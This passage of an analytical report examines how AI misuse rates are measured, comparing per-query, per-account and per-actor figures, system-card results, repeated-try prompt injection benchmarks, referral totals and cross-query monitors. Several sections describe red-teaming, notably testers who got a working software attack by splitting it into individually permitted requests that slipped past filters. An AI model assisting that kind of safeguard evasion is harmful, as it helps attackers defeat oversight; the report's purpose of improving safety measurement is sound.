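The share of accounts that get a harmful answer has the same weakness. In the month above, with independent tries and one account per actor, that share is 63%. Suppose each actor doubles their tries to 400 and spreads them evenly over ten accounts. The share of accounts that get a harmful answer falls to 18%, but the share of actors who get one rises to 87%.

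The rate per actor is the hardest of the four to game, but it leaves out how many actors there are. At a 2% success rate, 20 of 1,000 actors succeed. If the rate halves to 1% while the number of actors grows to 5,000, then 50 succeed.

### What the system cards measure

Developers publish most of their safety rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a model released in September 2026. The company followed it in November with the model described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One of the system card's main figures is a rate per harmful query. To measure this, Anthropic sent Claude Fable 5.1 harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages and counted the responses that did not help with the harm.

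| Model | Harmless responses, software interface | Harmless responses, claude.ai app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |

The app adds safety instructions to every conversation, which the software interface, or API, does not do by default. Fable 5.1 fails on 5.3% of harmful requests through the API and 0.5% in the app, so its failure rate is about eleven times higher through the API. Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5.1 through the API but less safe in the app, so the models' ranking also depends on which setting is measured.

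Neither column gives the failure rate an attacker would encounter. The tests leave out the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its products, so they make the model look easier to misuse than it is. But real attackers don't stick to a fixed list of requests, as the tests do. Anthropic also grades strictly. Many of the answers about illegal drugs that it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included some practical detail.

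OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its main test cases from real conversations in which earlier models did not respond ideally. This makes the test useful for checking whether a new model has improved. But OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying them by the number of queries ChatGPT receives would not give a reliable estimate of total errors.

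Both companies also test longer conversations, in which another AI model plays the user. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that followed its policies in simulated conversations about mental health. A model that gave one bad reply in every 20-reply conversation would score 0% by Anthropic's method and 95% by OpenAI's.

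Anthropic's child safety results show how much safety rates per request and per conversation can differ. Through the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately in only 84% of conversations. Length alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a conversation would need about 174 replies to reach a 16% chance of failure. The simulated users steer the model step by step, and the grading covers everything it writes. In the app, the model behaved appropriately in all of these conversations.

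A test of Claude as a coding agent comes closer to the invented month. Anthropic ran 61 malicious requests ten times each on Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. The model refused in 90.3% of the 610 runs, which leaves about 59 in which it did not. If those 59 runs came from as few requests as possible, only six of the 61 requests got through. If instead every run had the same independent chance of getting through, about 39 requests did so at least once. Anthropic already has all ten results for each request, so it could report which figure is closer to the truth without running new tests.

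### What happens after more tries

The most detailed figures broken down by number of attempts are for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. This differs from a user asking for harmful help because the victim is usually the agent's user, but the attacker can retry in much the same way.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs a benchmark of such attacks across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of tries.

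| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

After 15 tries, the gap between the best and worst models is 5.5 percentage points, though the three may look about equally safe in the first column. The risk for Fable 5 grows a little more slowly than it would if every try had the same 0.6% chance of success, which would give 5.8% after ten tries and 8.6% after 15. Some scenarios are evidently harder to break than others, a variation that SABER takes into account.

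In Anthropic's comparison, the lowest failure rate for a Google model is 9.2% after 15 tries, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra on a nearly identical set of attacks, down from 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The same improvement looks larger on OpenAI's own prompt injection test, where the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold reduction instead of a threefold one. The two tests use different attacks and count failures differently, so the number of tries explains only part of the gap.

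Fable 5.1's low rates are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a single attack would be roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. Fable 5.1 is very probably better than Opus 5 on this benchmark, but how much better is uncertain.

In a harder test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 tries at each. For this test, Anthropic publishes both the share of tries that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column below is calculated from the share of successful tries.

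| Model and safeguards | Successful tries | Scenarios broken at least once | Expected if every try had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 with extra screening | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 with extra screening | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The last row closely matches the invented month, with 200 tries at each target and a failure rate of 0.39%. The attacker broke 28% of the scenarios. That figure would have been 54% if every try had the same chance of success, and about 2% if the successes were concentrated in as few scenarios as possible. Nobody could have calculated the 28% from the failure rate alone.

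For Opus 5, the extra screening, which checks what the agent reads for hidden instructions, cut successful tries by 85% but broken scenarios by only 59%. A developer that published only the 85% figure would describe its filter accurately but mislead readers about what a persistent attacker could do.

The first two rows mostly describe the older Claude Opus 4.8, because a filter diverted 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 to be answered by that model. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although by the rule of three its true failure rate could be as high as 0.8%. Anthropic points out that real attackers can't usually practise on their exact target, and that repeated tries make them easier to detect.

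Both companies also test their models against persistent users. OpenAI lets an automated attacker adjust its strategy over several turns and counts the model as successful only if it resists all *n* attacks. Anthropic gives an automated attacker up to 400 calls to a model and lets it return to an earlier point when it is blocked. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. The resulting success rate is close to a rate per misuse attempt, because it ignores how many refusals came before the success. It would be even more useful alongside results for human testers, including how long they took to evade the safeguards.

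### Totals without a denominator

System cards describe tests, so outsiders have to look elsewhere to learn what happens among real users. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say how this compared with earlier quarters, which countries were involved, how many referrals led to arrests or how large a pool of users the referrals came from.

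The 200 referrals amount to one for every six million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. This rate doesn't measure the share of users who are dangerous, because it leaves out everyone OpenAI missed and everyone whose threats did not seem imminent, and it includes people who may have planned nothing. If the total doubled next quarter, the cause could be an increase in violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police.

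One referral that OpenAI cited as evidence of its success led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police, and released him with an electronic bracelet after 54 days. Rijo writes that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's queries, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, nobody can judge whether the model gave meaningful help, refused or tried to talk him out of it.

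The child safety total is much larger. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children for January to June 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. But OpenAI explained with the 2025 figures that it may submit several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. The 126,597 reports could therefore concern nearly that many people, or about 12,700 if each person had ten reports.

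ChatGPT also gained many users over that year, and OpenAI may have become better at finding illegal material. The published totals also don't separate images that users uploaded from harmful answers that the model gave. They show that OpenAI detects a lot of child abuse material and that its reports have increased, but not whether its models have become safer.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026, but the company has not said which metrics it will include. New safeguards will make it more important whether OpenAI counts conversations or accounts. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. If someone's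 account is paused after five such chats, the statistics could then show five dangerous conversations or one paused account.

### The social media comparison

Social media companies have dealt with a similar problem by measuring *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, estimates this by having reviewers label the content in a random sample of views. For the third quarter of 2020, Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube has published a similar figure, which it calls the violative view rate.

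Prevalence has a clear advantage over a count of removed posts or banned accounts because it is based on a sample of all views, which includes material that the filters missed. If a company improves its filters, the number of posts it removes may go up while prevalence goes down.

Views are a sensible unit for social media, since a post that a million people see usually does more harm than one that nobody sees. A chatbot's answer normally has a single reader, and the harm depends on what that reader does next. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent of prevalence is the rate over all queries, which was one in ten million in the invented month. That rate is the least informative about individual actors.

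It is also much harder to measure. At Facebook's 2020 rate, a random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 100 views of hate speech. To find 100 harmful answers in the invented month, reviewers would have to read about a billion queries. Reading mainly the queries that filters flag would save most of that work. But even if reviewers found nothing harmful in 100,000 of the unflagged queries, by the rule of three there could still be up to 300,000 harmful ones among ten billion, more than the 200,000 the developer knew about.

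### Why rates per actor are difficult

To calculate a rate per actor, a developer has to link each actor's accounts, and any linking rule will produce errors. A loose rule may treat a whole university as one actor because its students share a network, while a strict rule will leave some of an actor's accounts unlinked.

Better linking requires more surveillance. Most of the people whose details a developer would compare have done nothing wrong, and many tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information for this reason. In one of its filter tests, Anthropic partly avoids the problem by having a model grade samples of real traffic and reporting only aggregate results. That works for counting queries, but following one person over several months is more intrusive.

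The developer also has to guess why people send harmful requests. People who test safeguards look much like attackers, since they send these requests deliberately and keep trying. Two firms that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1 sent it more than 13,000 prompts between them. In the invented month, that would be over 6% of all harmful queries. Anthropic knows who those testers are, but it can't always tell an independent researcher from a criminal.

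Some actors never send a query that looks harmful. Testers from one of the firms, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws, but never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Anthropic also describes ten sessions in which the testers split the work into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as asking for a repair, a test of the repair or an explanation of a type of flaw. They did not show the model the target or the overall goal. In four of these sessions they got a working attack, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

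The safeguards did not fail on any query in those sessions, because every request was permitted. Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results without help, so the uplift may have been small. The method is still a serious problem for anyone counting misuse. Suppose 50 more actors in the invented month got useful help this way without sending any openly harmful queries. If 20 of the 1,000 known actors succeeded, the true total would be 70 of 1,050 actors. The developer would report a rate of 2%, but the correct rate would be 6.7%.

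### Detecting misuse across queries

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have worked on monitors that judge a series of requests together instead of one at a time. The usual approach is to keep a record of a user's requests and have a model assess what they could be used for in combination. This can catch someone who asks for the parts of an attack one by one, but the record has to include the earlier parts, and longer records contain more harmless requests that happen to look like parts of an attack.

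Developers have begun to use such methods. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. The company also reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on challenging conversations about violence and self-harm in which no single message typically reveals the danger. It has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the flags are accurate, this should lower the success rate of the most dangerous users without making the model less helpful to everyone else. The average refusal rate would barely change, because so few users are affected.

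Anthropic screens every query to Fable 5.1 for signs of hacking and passes suspicious traffic to a second model, which determines whether to block the conversation. It trained this system mainly on long tasks because these make widespread abuse possible. The filters caught essentially every example in Anthropic's own test of harmful requests, but the Trajectory Labs testers got useful pieces past them. One company's monitoring also doesn't cover the requests that an actor sends to another company's model.

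Better detection will make the statistics harder to compare over time. If a developer starts to recognise harmful tasks that users split into smaller requests, the number of misuse attempts it records will rise even if nobody behaves differently. The developer could correct for this by running the new monitor on a sample of any older conversations it still has and publishing both the old and new results.

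### The numbers an outsider would need

A handful of figures would allow a rough estimate of the total risk from one kind of misuse, such as ransomware:

1. The number of actors who seriously sought help, with a range that allows for those the developer missed.
2. How many tries they made, including the share who made more than 100 or 1,000.
3. The share who got meaningful assistance at least once, and the share who got enough for a whole project.
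4. How many of the successful actors used the same jailbreak, and how long it kept working.

Outside experts would have to add the uplift, because a developer can't usually see what people do after they close the chat. The estimate is then

expected extra harms = actors × share who get meaningful assistance × rise in each one's chance of causing harm

In the invented month, suppose every harmful answer gives meaningful assistance, and an actor who gets at least one becomes one percentage point more likely to cause harm. If 633 actors got an answer, the expected number of extra harms is 6.3. If only 20 did, it is 0.2, and the chance of at least one extra harm is about 18% if the actors' outcomes are independent. The developer's published failure rate would be 0.5% in both cases.

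The second and fourth figures help with forecasts. If the 20 successful actors all relied on one jailbreak, blocking it might prevent nearly all of next month's harm. If 633 actors each got lucky after many tries, there would be no single jailbreak to block, and the developer would do better to limit retries. Knowing how many tries people make would also let outsiders choose the right column in a table of success rates, since a rate after 15 tries is of little use if most serious actors make 500.

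Readers also need to know what result would change a developer's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its newest model stays below the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what score would have crossed it. The same question applies to misuse rates. If a developer has not said beforehand that, for example, 50 successful actors a month would be too many, it can call almost any figure acceptable afterwards.

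Developers have a good reason not to publish everything at once, since attackers could use detailed figures to learn which safeguards are weak and how many tries they will probably need. But a count of successful actors from six months ago would reveal little to attackers, and a developer could show more recent and detailed records to an independent auditor. The number of serious actors, the first figure on the list, is a harder problem because it would still be uncertain even if every developer published all it knew.
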